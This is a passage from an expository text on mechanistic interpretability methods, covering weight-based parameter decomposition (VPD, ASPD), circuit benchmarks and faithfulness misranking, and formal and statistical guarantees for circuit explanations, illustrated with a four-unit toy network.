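The 2026 work on single weights expresses the hope that its methods can be applied to ordinary models once someone finds better units than the individual entries of a weight matrix. One way to look for such units is to learn a decomposition of the weights through training.

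## Splitting the weights into removable parts

Parameter decomposition splits a trained network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights. Researchers look for a split that lets them remove all but a few parts on any one input without changing the network's answer. The parts of such a split are candidates for the mechanisms the network learned. They are pieces of the network's own weights, unlike the entries of a transcoder, which belong to a second model.

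Activation methods show what was active on an input and what effect it had, but *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) points out that they give no canonical way to divide the model itself into reusable mechanisms. If training encodes mechanisms in the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them.

### From APD to VPD

The first method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), dates from early 2025. Each of its components was a full set of weights for the network. On each input, APD used gradients to estimate how much every component mattered, kept the k highest-scoring components, and trained them to reproduce the network's output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes three problems with APD: every component takes up as much memory as the network, the researcher has to guess k in advance, and gradient scores are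 often poor estimates of the effect of removing a component.

SPD uses much smaller parts than APD. It trains a function to predict which parts matter on each input, then checks the predictions by removing random amounts of the other parts. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in every toy network it was tested on, including two that were too difficult for APD. A related method, L3D, also looks for directions among the weights, but it reconstructs gradients for individual inputs instead of the weights.

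Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended SPD to a small but complete language model. They call the new version adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) because it also searches for the most damaging removals.

### Rank-one parts

VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ

Each product of a column u and a row vᵀ is a rank-one matrix. On an input x, this part computes the number v·x and adds that multiple of u to the matrix's output. Δ is defined as whatever the other parts miss, so the parts and Δ always sum exactly to the original matrix. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which lets the method represent mechanisms in superposition.

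The input weights of the four-unit network form a matrix with one row per hidden unit and one column each for a and b. Two rank-one parts add up to it:

- **The a-part** reads a and writes it to h1 and h2, so v = (1, 0) and u = (1, 1, 0, 0).
- **The b-part** reads b and writes it to h3 and h4, so v = (0, 1) and u = (0, 0, 1, 1).

### Removal in any combination

An ordinary circuit test removes everything outside the circuit at once. VPD's standard is stricter, because what remains must reproduce the output when the unimportant parts are removed in any combination and by any amount.

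If the parts are the four hidden units, the claim that only h1 matters passes the ordinary test but fails the stricter one. It passes the ordinary test because h1 alone gives s = a and y = a. But if h3 is kept as well, s = a + 2b, and the output at a = 0, b = 1 is 1 instead of 0. This happens because h3 and h4 can be removed together but not separately. Under the stricter test, a set of units must include both to pass on all four inputs, so both count as important.

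Splitting the input weights avoids this. If a researcher scales the b-part by any amount r between 0 and 1, the hidden units become (a, a, rb, rb), and

s = 2a + 2rb − 2rb = 2a

The r drops out, so the b-part can be removed, wholly or partly, on every input. The a-part can be removed when a = 0. When a = 1, keeping half of it is enough, because that still brings s to 1. The split therefore correctly shows that the network uses a but not b, which no choice of whole units could show under the same test.

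Bushnaq and colleagues use a lookup table to show how weaker tests fail. The table has a separate part for each training input, which produces the right output when it is the only part present and is declared important on that input alone. One last part, never important, makes the total equal the original weights. This decomposition sums correctly, uses one part per input and reproduces every output, yet nobody had to look inside the network to build it. In the four-unit network, such a table could handle the input (1, 1) correctly with a part that feeds b to h3, but the same part would change the answer at (0, 1) from 0 to 1. The table fails the stricter test, which requires each part to be harmless on all the inputs where it supposedly doesn't matter.

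The test also makes it possible to combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second, the two sets together should explain the output on both. Without this property, explanations of single prompts might never combine into an explanation of the model.

### What the training rewards

A second network predicts an importance value g, between 0 and 1, for every part at every position in the text. During training, the software multiplies each part by

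m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 always stays at full strength, and a part with g = 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1. In the four-unit network, the b-part has importance 0 on every input, while the a-part has importance 0 when a = 0 and needs only 0.5 when a = 1. Training then minimises a weighted total of five quantities:

- **Error under random removal:** how far the output moves from the original when every r is random.
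- **Error under adversarial removal:** the same error when an optimiser chooses the values of r to make it as large as possible.
- **Importance:** the sum of all the values g^p, where the exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. This favours using few parts at each position.
- **Frequency:** an extra charge for parts that are important often.
- **Leftover:** the squared size of Δ.

The failed claim about h1 shows the difference between random and adversarial removal. At a = 0, b = 1, random strengths for h3 and h4 give an average output of about 0.29, but the worst strengths give 1. When many parts are removed at random, the effects partly cancel, so an average can hide a serious fault. Bushnaq and colleagues found that decompositions trained without the adversary could do worse than random guessing when an adversary chose the removals.

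The frequency penalty discourages parts that combine unrelated jobs, such as those in earlier decompositions that did one thing when their reading was strongly positive and something else when it was strongly negative. With g at 0 or 1, the penalty for a part that is important at n positions is n · log₂(1 + n), apart from a constant factor. One part needed at eight positions therefore adds 25.4, while two parts needed at four positions each add 18.6 in total. This favors separating jobs that the network does at different times, but it does not separate two mechanisms that the network always uses together.

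Even a correct decomposition can fail a test in which an adversary chooses which unused mechanisms to remove. In a network with superposition, each unused mechanism adds a little noise, and the noise mostly cancels. An adversary could change the output by removing only the unused mechanisms whose noise is negative. When testing a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use one set of removals for a whole batch of texts, so that it can't exploit the noise on each text separately.

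### A four-layer model in 10,000 parts

The decomposed model has four layers and 67 million weights, of which about 28 million lie outside the tables that convert tokens to and from activations. VPD split the 24 matrices containing those 28 million weights into 38,912 parts. The model made meaningful use of only about 10,000 of these parts, and needed an average of 205 at each position in a text.

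The table gives the model's prediction loss, where lower is better. Every row after the first leaves out Δ. The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it reached the same loss.

| Parts present | Loss | Equivalent point in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
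| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The parts nearly add up to the model, but the important ones alone predict text about as well as the original did 12% of the way through training. That is an achievement for a decomposition of every layer at once, but the explanation includes only part of what the model learned in the remaining 88% of training.

Adversarial removal does more damage. The divergence between the decomposed model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, 3.8 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. If the divergence is in the usual natural-log units, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would be no more than 10.8 away from the original. So removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts makes the model far worse than uniform guessing, and the decomposition doesn't meet its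 own standard as stated. Bushnaq and colleagues think much greater robustness is achievable, but they don't know how much is necessary. For now they suggest asking whether the decomposition is robust to the removals that someone would actually want to make.

The most useful results concern attention, which transcoders leave unexplained. In the second layer, one query part and one key part together make the model attend to recent tokens. Both parts are important at nearly every position and spread across several heads. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query parts barely changed it. Someone studying one head at a time would have found a "previous token head" and missed the other heads that contribute to the same behaviour.

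### Six parts or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the parts a model needs to continue "The princess lost" with "her". When the parts only had to preserve this prediction with everything else removed, the search returned six parts in two pathways. One pathway carries gender information from "princess" to the next position, and the other responds to "lost" by favouring a pronoun. The six parts gave "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the full model. They also produced "her" when the researchers replaced "princess" with "lady".

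Four steps of adversarial removal reduced that probability to less than 0.0005. A search that included an adversary kept 150 parts, and the same attack then reduced the probability only to 0.443. According to the researchers, the six parts are enough to produce the word, but they don't suppress other pathways that would predict something else. A circuit that outperforms the model it is meant to explain is therefore suspect. The researchers expect the same problem in much of the published work on circuits, since most searches use no adversary.

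The larger graph may include too many parts, though. The stricter test counts a part as important even if it only cancels another, as it does with h3 and h4 when the parts are whole units. Some of the 150 parts may be on the list only because VPD divided the weights in the wrong places. The count is a good reason to doubt the six-part account, but it doesn't measure how many mechanisms the model uses.

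### Attribution graphs and computational graphs

The diagrams of these pathways are attribution graphs, like those for transcoders. The strength of a connection from one part to another is

slope × activation of the source × importance of the source

where the slope counts only the direct effect. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that explaining such a graph doesn't explain the network's computational graph, which would specify how each value depends on the ones before it. Nobody can calculate the model's output from an attribution graph alone.

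In the four-unit network, the computational graph reduces to "double a, then clip the result to the range from 0 to 1", which gives the output on any input. An attribution graph at a = b = 1, where every gradient is zero, scores the a-part's effect on y as zero, although y would be 0 without that part. The attribution score therefore misses what the part does, even though the decomposition found the right part. A full account would have to replace single scores with functions at the nonlinearities, where parts interact. The researchers have begun to study these interactions but describe their results as preliminary.

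### Transcoders under the same objective

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four of the model's blocks of neurons at once. VPD lost less accuracy for a given number of active elements, under three ways of counting them. But VPD had an advantage in this comparison because it trains on the model's final output and transcoders normally don't.

When both methods were trained on the final output, VPD's clear advantage disappeared. The best transcoders raised the loss by only 0.18 under the conditions they were trained for, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD. Under other conditions, the transcoders did much worse, while VPD's result hardly changed. Transcoders trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when each one received the output of the transcoders before it. The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for particular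 errors instead of copying what each block computes, so VPD's stability is better evidence in its favor than its original lead.

VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. When the researchers increased the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly every entry available. Only 2.7% of the parts in a small decomposition had more than one close match in a large one, compared with 57% of the entries in a transcoder. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because many VPD parts have no close match at all in another run and so can't have more than one.

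Repeated runs of VPD with different random starting points also found rather different parts. A part's reading direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.52 with its closest match in another run, and whole parts averaged 0.28. Single-layer transcoders trained in the standard way reached 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct decomposition and suspect that many may be equally faithful. If so, anyone making a claim about a particular part should report whether that part reappears in repeated runs.

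### An edit by hand

Someone who understands a model's weights should be able to edit them and predict the effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a part that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and replaced its output direction with one that makes the letter "o" more likely. The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

The researchers compared this hand edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small adjustment to the weights. LoRA trained on ten examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the hand edit did, but the rest of the dataset more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept and say they picked the task because a few parts seemed to deal only with emoticons.

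The edit is good evidence about what the part reads. It runs in the model's real weights, without the network that predicts importance, so the reading direction must pick out emoticons fairly well by itself. The edit is much weaker evidence about what the part originally did, because the researchers discarded the direction in which it wrote.

### How direct is it?

Goodfire, the interpretability company where most of VPD's main developers work, presents the method as a way to understand a model's computations as well as its activations. This description has some merit, because VPD has two properties that a transcoder doesn't guarantee: anyone can check that the parts add up to the original weights, and every combination of parts is a possible set of weights for the same architecture.

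But the weights don't determine the split. The input weights of the four-unit network are also the sum of a part that reads a + b and one that reads a − b:

½ (1, 1, 1, 1)ᵀ(1, 1) + ½ (1, 1, −1, −1)ᵀ(1, −1)

This sum is as exact as the split into the a-part and the b-part. VPD's penalties are lower for the a-part and b-part, because the alternative needs one of its parts even at a = 0, b = 1, where the first split needs none. This difference depends on the training data. If training included only (0, 0) and (1, 1), then a − b would always be 0, each split would need half of one part at (1, 1), and the importance penalty would be the same for both.

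The importance values are even further from direct inspection. The network that predicts them is an eight-layer transformer, and its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It reads activations from every layer and from later positions in the text, which the original model can't use when it predicts the next word. Removal tests limit how misleading its predictions can be, but they sample only some of the possible removals. VPD therefore infers structure, though it builds that structure from weights that anyone can inspect. The case that it has found the right parts depends on the penalties, the training text and the strength of the adversary.

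Rewarding explanations with few parts creates another difficulty. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) warns that if a model has several mechanisms for the same job, a decomposition can reproduce the output with some of them and omit the rest. The paper looked for parts whose removal does great damage when only the circuit is running but little damage in the full model, a sign that the full model has a backup. In a small attention-only model used to test redundancy, the decomposition missed many parts that had duplicates in Δ. A decomposition for code that uses the Python libraries numpy and pandas seemed to capture everything relevant, but one for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, showed preliminary signs of missing some backups.

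The every-subset test doesn't prevent this. Suppose the a-part of the four-unit network is split into one piece that feeds h1 and another that feeds h2. As long as the first piece stays in place, s is at least 1 whenever a = 1, so the second can be removed in any combination. VPD's importance penalty would favor the undivided a-part, but both versions pass the removal test, and in the divided version the second piece is assigned no importance even though it could do the whole job alone.

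### Tying the parts to activations

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) agree that the weights alone leave too many possible splits, and they use activations to choose among them. Their method, ASPD, trains a sparse dictionary and a set of rank-one parts together. Each dictionary entry has one part, which is active exactly when the entry is. Training requires the entries to rebuild the model's activations and the active parts to reproduce the output of the matrix under study. This gives the parts a training signal at their own layer, whereas in VPD the signal comes from changes in the final output.

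To compare the methods, Cao and colleagues gave a language model four passages on which a part was active and a fifth from a different part, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20. They tested one weight matrix in each of three models and also included a transcoder, which they treat as a special case of their approach.

| Model | VPD | VPD with a local objective | Transcoder | ASPD |
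|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

VPD's parts were at or near chance in the two larger models and stayed near chance when the researchers ignored low importance values. Edits gave similar results. With ASPD, removing the parts that seemed to control a chosen feature in Qwen affected that feature 6.7 times as selectively as removing random parts, but with VPD it was only 0.9 times as selective.

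These results give reason to doubt that VPD already works on large models, but the developers of a rival method produced them, training VPD themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues say that several of VPD's settings need extensive tuning for each new model. The tests also covered only one matrix per model, which is narrow for a method designed to decompose all the matrices together.

Cao and colleagues tried adding VPD's requirements to ASPD, that the parts sum to the weights and hold up under independent removal, but left both out after finding mixed or negative effects. ASPD's parts therefore only need to approximate a matrix on typical activations, and the dictionary determines when each part is on. This makes ASPD closer to a transcoder than to an exact split of the weights. ASPD's parts are easier to label, but it lacks the requirements that VPD relies on as evidence that the model uses the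 parts.

Interventions provide better evidence. Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small without using labels from the indirect-object circuit in training, and found parts that matched several of the circuit's known steps. In one S-inhibition head, removing a matched pair of query and key parts from the real weights greatly weakened the head's attention to the repeated name. The match was incomplete, however. In an earlier head, the method found a part for "token following a name" where the known circuit needs the more specific "token after John", and the researchers could only partly explain several other parts.

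## Checking claimed circuits against known mechanisms and proofs

Cao and colleagues judged their method partly by how well the parts it found matched the published circuit for identifying indirect objects. Wang and colleagues inferred that circuit from patching GPT-2, so it is itself a hypothesis. A firmer check is to test a method on a system that people already understand, or to derive a mathematical guarantee from an explanation.

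### A microprocessor with a known design

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the standard methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Other researchers had photographed the chip and worked out its wiring, so a computer could simulate all 3,510 of its transistors. Jonas and Kording used three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the equivalent of an animal's behaviours.

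Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out using registers, which hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A good method should recover at least some of this hierarchy.

Lesions are neuroscience's equivalent of ablation. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of three games. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for 1,560. Another 186 were necessary for only one game. No transistor on the chip is specialised for a game, because each belongs to a simple device, such as an adder, that every program can use. A careless researcher could still conclude from the lesion results that some transistors are specific to Donkey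 Kong.

Other methods also found real patterns but explained the chip poorly. Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although the ones the researchers examined had no direct role in setting it. Granger causality tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's. It correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which stores results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Compressing the activity of every transistor into six signals recovered the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but neither explains how the chip adds two numbers.

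Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors to brains. Neural networks are more like the simulated chip than brains are in one respect, because researchers can inspect them completely and make any intervention. The methods fell short on the chip even with unlimited data, so complete access alone is unlikely to make similar methods work on a network.

In another respect, the experiment was harder than current interpretability research. The researchers tested the chip only while it was starting a game, which involves many computations at once. They note that lesions would have been far more informative if they had controlled the exact code the chip was running. Interpretability researchers can often get similar control, for example by patching between two sentences that differ in a single name. The study's warning therefore applies most directly to researchers who ablate single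 components and name each one after the behaviour that fails.

Trained neural networks are harder to analyze than the chip because nobody knows in advance which modules they contain, or whether they have any. People designed the chip in modules, and Jonas and Kording point out that anyone who knew that processors have adders could have searched for one. Failure on the chip is therefore a good reason to doubt that a method works on trained networks, though success would be weak evidence that it does.

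### Networks with a mechanism chosen in advance

A neural network's mechanism can also be known because someone chose it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two sources of such networks. Tracr compiles a program into the weights of a transformer, so the program is the right explanation by construction. InterpBench is a collection of "semi-synthetic" transformers built to carry out a specified algorithm in specified components. One general way to impose a mechanism on a network is to run interchange interventions during training and adjust the weights until each intervention has the effect it should have under the algorithm.

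A third resource, the benchmark MIB, standardises two tests of interpretability methods. One measures how well a method locates the circuit for a behaviour, and the other measures how well it locates a variable of a proposed algorithm.

Geng and colleagues tested ten InterpBench tasks with four discovery methods, namely ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and Edge-SP, which uses optimisation to learn which connections to keep. Each method had to return circuits with as many connections as the planted one. The researchers then counted how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts. On every task, average agreement was at least 99.7% for EAP-IG and above 93% for ACDC and Edge-SP. EAP averaged only 26% on one task and 59% on another.

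EAP-IG's high scores don't show that it found the planted mechanisms. The planted circuits scored between 97.3% and 100%, and EAP-IG's average score equalled or beat the planted circuit's on all ten tasks, so a circuit can evidently reproduce a model's answers better than the mechanism the model was built to use.

Even with a planted mechanism, researchers have to decide what counts as running it alone. The planted circuit for one task has 30 connections, but Geng and colleagues had to keep all 587 outgoing connections of its components to reproduce the way InterpBench runs it. Other circuits for that task could then have 587 connections too, and many of those could be unrelated to the planted algorithm.

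The usual objection to built networks is that they may be unlike trained ones, and this is hard to avoid. Developers can't be sure which algorithm a network learned in ordinary training, but if they force an algorithm on it, they can't be sure that ordinary training would produce anything similar. The forced algorithm may sit in neat, separate components, whereas an ordinary model may have backups, superposition and several mechanisms for the same job. As with the chip, a method that fails on a built network has a clear fault, but one that succeeds may still fail on an ordinary model.

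### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Discovery methods and benchmarks both need a score that ranks better circuits higher. Geng and colleagues tested whether faithfulness is such a score. They used the ten InterpBench tasks and four tasks in ordinary language models: identifying indirect objects, comparing years, completing Python documentation and predicting acronyms.

They always compared two circuits of the same size, using two measures:

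- **Faithfulness** was how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts, measured by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.
- **Behaviour** was how often the circuit gave the full model's answer on 100 other prompts. (For comparing years, it was how often the circuit named a later year.)

A misranking occurs when the circuit with the worse behaviour gets the better faithfulness score. To rule out the discovery methods as the cause, the researchers first made circuits by swapping components in and out of the reference circuits. Misrankings occurred on all 14 tasks, in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs of edited circuits, when the researchers replaced all activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts.

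They then compared circuits that the same discovery method had found for the same task, again with activations from other prompts. "Loss" is the average difference in behaviour, in percentage points, between the two circuits in a misranked pair.

| Method | Language models: pairs misranked | Loss | InterpBench: pairs misranked | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 7.2% | 0.32 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 2.5% | 0.11 |
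| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 8.4% | 0.34 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 | 16.2% | 0.12 |

With the four methods pooled, faithfulness misranked 18.0% of pairs in the language models and 8.7% on InterpBench. The tasks and models differ in many ways, but we would expect this gap if built networks are easier to explain than ordinary ones.

Most of the losses are small. Each circuit ran three times on the 100 behaviour prompts, with different replacement activations, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a one-point loss is three answers out of 300. The two measures also use different prompts, so two nearly equal circuits can swap ranks by chance. But among the edited circuits for language models, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings involved a loss of at least five points.

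The two measures can also disagree without either being wrong. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The first circuit's KL divergence is 0.007 and the second's is 1.39, so the first scores much better on faithfulness because it more closely matches the model's confidence. But only the second picks the same name as the model.

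The behaviour measure also depends on which activations replace the missing units. In the four-unit network, if zero replaces the missing unit's activation, the circuit {h1, h3, h4} is right on all four inputs and the circuit {h1, h2, h3} is right on three. If the replacement is the unit's value on a randomly chosen input, each circuit is right 75% of the time. A measurement without replacements can't settle which circuit is better, because it requires running the whole network, which contains both.

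This matters most for the study's worst figures, which come from calculating faithfulness with zeros instead of activations from other prompts. Faithfulness then misranked 53.4% of pairs of edited circuits on the years task, with an average loss of 25.5 points. The researchers still used activations from other prompts to measure behaviour, so these figures partly measure how much the two kinds of replacement disagree. Zeros are probably the worse choice, for the reasons that Wang and colleagues gave, but the researchers assumed this and did not test it.

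Geng and colleagues also compared each discovered circuit with the reference circuit for its task, and always counted the one that behaved better as the better circuit. By this standard, faithfulness measured with zero ablation misranked 44.7% of the pairs for EAP-IG on InterpBench, where the reference circuits are planted. But EAP-IG's circuits nearly always matched or beat the planted circuits' behaviour, so nearly all of these "errors" must be cases in which faithfulness preferred the planted mechanism. The researchers acknowledge that their results show a failure to rank circuits by behaviour, not a failure to identify mechanisms.

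### Restoring the original signals

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. Replacing the signals outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, and these changes may disrupt one circuit more than another.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the discovery methods' circuits. The two circuits in each pair differed in behaviour by at least half a point, and faithfulness ranked the worse one higher on both sets of prompts. They then gave both circuits some of the full model's original signals, trying up to 50 selections of signals per pair, and checked whether the faithfulness ranking reversed. For 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection reversed the ranking on both the prompts used in the search and the other set. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough.

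So the replaced signals affect which circuit scores better, and often only a few of them matter. The result is weaker evidence that restoring signals makes the score more accurate because, as the researchers concede, the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not compute by itself. The strength of the 96 out of 100 result also depends on how often the same search, with 50 attempts, would overturn a correct ranking.

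I think the study is good evidence that faithfulness is a poor way to choose between circuits with similar scores, especially if the experimenter uses only one kind of replacement. It also found that, in some cases, three different faithfulness scores were all better for the circuit with worse behaviour, so agreement between scores is only weakly reassuring.

### Explanations that shorten a proof

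A proof can test an explanation without relying on replacement activations from a sample of prompts. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of whether an explanation helps to prove a minimum accuracy for a model from its weights. Wu and colleagues later applied this test to group multiplication.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP layers. The head pays more attention to larger numbers, and raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. It then copies whatever it attends to.

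Running a model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs can prove its accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but an explanation makes shorter proofs possible. Attention mixes what the head copies from each position, and if the right answer scores highest in each of a set of simpler cases, it also scores highest in mixtures of them. A proof can therefore check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Attention also depends almost entirely on a number's size, so a still shorter proof can treat many of the smaller numbers together.

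| Proof | Calculations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Also use the attention pattern to group cases | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs guarantee less because they have to assume worst-case values for anything the explanation leaves out. An ordinary ablation might instead replace those parts with their averages.

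In the four-unit network, h3 and h4 always cancel. A proof that uses this fact can show that y = a by checking two cases, a = 0 and a = 1. A proof that uses only the bounds on h3 and h4, which each lie between 0 and 1, has to allow 2·h3 − 2·h4 to be anything from −2 to 2. That range is wide enough to flip the output in either case, so the second proof guarantees only 0% accuracy, although the network never makes a mistake.

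Gross and colleagues had the same difficulty. The attention scores in their models depend almost entirely on the size of the earlier number. But when they separately simplified each of the matrices that produce those scores, the worst-case errors multiplied until the guarantee was useless. They suspect that the failure of small errors to add up in a network often has no short explanation. That would be a serious obstacle in larger models, where errors pass through many more layers.

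*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs for grading any causal explanation on both accuracy and simplicity. Both grades are necessary because running the model on every input gives the best guarantee without explaining anything. The grades also depend on the proof writer's skill. When Gross and colleagues left one algebraic trick out of their shortest proof, the guarantee fell from 70.2% to 34.9% with about the same number of calculations.

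A short proof with a good guarantee shows that an explanation captures something true about the weights across the whole set of inputs, though another explanation might do as well. So far the evidence comes from toy tasks, and Gross and colleagues say their proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights.

### Guarantees over every nearby input

Other researchers have sought guarantees for circuits that a search has found. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network and give it to a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's possible outputs. The verifier can certify two properties:

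- **Input robustness:** the circuit's output stays within a set distance of the network's for every input in a continuous region, such as all images that differ slightly from a given photograph. The activations outside the circuit stay fixed.
- **Patching robustness:** the circuit's output on a given input stays within that distance whichever activations from the region replace those outside the circuit.

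On a network that classifies handwritten digits, only 19% of the circuits found by an ordinary search were robust to input changes. When the search used a verifier, all of them were robust, but they averaged 16 neurons instead of 13, and the search took about ten minutes instead of 0.3 seconds. The experiments covered only small vision models because verifiers don't yet scale to the largest networks.

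Hadad and colleagues also show that "minimal" can mean several things. A circuit is locally minimal if removing any single component breaks it. In the four-unit network with zero ablation, a search that tries to remove h1 first will end with {h2, h3, h4}. This circuit is locally minimal, but removing h3 and h4 together does not break it. A circuit is subset-minimal if removing any group of components also breaks it. A simple search is certain to find a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. The four-unit network does not meet that condition, because adding h3 to the working circuit {h1} breaks it.

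More than one circuit can meet even the stricter standard. The paper's toy example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and an output that always equals x₂. One component carries x₂ directly and is a complete circuit by itself. Another circuit combines a component that carries x₁ with one that carries x₁ XOR x₂, which also gives x₂. Both circuits are correct on every input, and neither works if a component is removed, but they compute the answer differently. Preferring the circuit with the fewest components would favour the first, but it would leave h1 and h2 tied in the four-unit network.

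### Guarantees about the choice of examples

Circuits often change when researchers change the examples they use to find them. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, put a limit on this for any discovery method. They delete examples at random, run the method on those that remain, and repeat this many times. If p is the share of runs that include a component, and τ is a threshold of at least 0.5, then the component is

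- in the circuit if p > τ,
- out of the circuit if 1 − p > τ,
- undecided otherwise.

With high confidence, the decisions on the first two groups would stay the same after any r additions, deletions or substitutions in the set of examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(chance of deleting each example), rounded down

For instance, with τ = 0.9 and a 90% chance of deletion, r is 4. A higher chance of deletion gives a stronger guarantee but leaves the method fewer examples in each run.

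Leaving out undecided components also seems to improve the circuits. Anani and colleagues report that their circuits have up to 80% fewer components than ordinary circuits and up to 56% higher accuracy. Their circuit for recognising African crocodiles kept neurons that respond to teeth but left out a neuron that responds to birds, which was presumably included before because of the particular photographs used.

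The certificate covers only the procedure's stability, so a procedure that consistently makes the same mistake can still be certified. If a search of the four-unit network always removed h1 first and then h3 and h4 together, it would return h2 from any examples that include both values of a. As long as nearly every run had such examples, the procedure would certify that h2 is in the circuit and h1 is not, even though the network adds both into s.

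### Guarantees about an average score

Asiaee addresses a more basic problem, which is that papers often report an average over a few thousand interventions without saying how uncertain it is. If a score lies between 0 and 1, and the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, a standard result (Hoeffding's inequality) puts the true average, with probability 1 − δ, within

√( log(2/δ) / 2n )

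of the measured one. For 2,000 tests and 95% confidence, that is 0.03. Researchers often watch the results come in and stop when they look good, which makes this guarantee invalid. Asiaee therefore uses intervals that remain valid however often someone checks them. The simplest version widens the margin to about 0.07, but a version that takes account of how much the scores actually vary reduces it to about 0.005.

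The certificate applies only to the kinds of input and intervention the researcher specified. In one experiment, a simplified description of a digit-reading network kept 256 of the 512 neurons in a layer. It matched the full network in 99% of tests when each neuron's value had a 10% chance of being swapped between two images, but in only 69% when the chance was 50%.

Asiaee also certified the recovery scores of circuits of five sizes for the indirect-object task in GPT-2. The three-head circuit recovered 96.4% and the full 13-head circuit 97.2%. All five have a certified recovery of at least 95%, so the certificates give little reason to prefer one over another. Asiaee says explicitly that the method reliably estimates a score but does not establish whether an explanation captures the right causal structure.

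The smallest circuit can succeed because its three heads are the name movers, whose clean activations already contain the result of the earlier heads' computation. Copying those activations restores "Mary" without repeating the steps that ruled out "John".

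## How a limited result becomes a claim to have found a structure

An accurate summary of Asiaee's smallest circuit is that three heads can restore GPT-2's answer once earlier heads have worked it out. "Three heads identify the indirect object" is easier to remember, but it is wrong because it leaves out the earlier heads. Overstatement in interpretability usually starts with a sound measurement, and each person who repeats the result leaves out another condition.

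### From an effect to a title

Suppose a researcher tests the four-unit network only at a = b = 1 and finds that setting h3 to zero changes the output. The researcher might then make four claims.

| Claim | Is it true? |
|---|---|
| Zeroing h3 at a = b = 1 changes y from 1 to 0 | Yes |
| h3 is the circuit for this output | h3 alone gives the right output here, but so does h1 alone, and so does h2 alone |
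| The network detects b | No, because y equals a on every input |
| Neural networks learn to detect b | No, and a test of one network could not have shown it |

Calling h3 "the circuit" implies that no other set of units would work. Saying that it "detects b" treats a result on one input as an ability, and the last claim extends that ability to untested networks.

The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 have also been described too broadly. In the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues write that these heads "collectively perform coreference resolution", which means working out which words refer to the same person or thing. But the circuit rules out the name that occurs twice, which isn't enough to work out whom "she" refers to in an ordinary paragraph.

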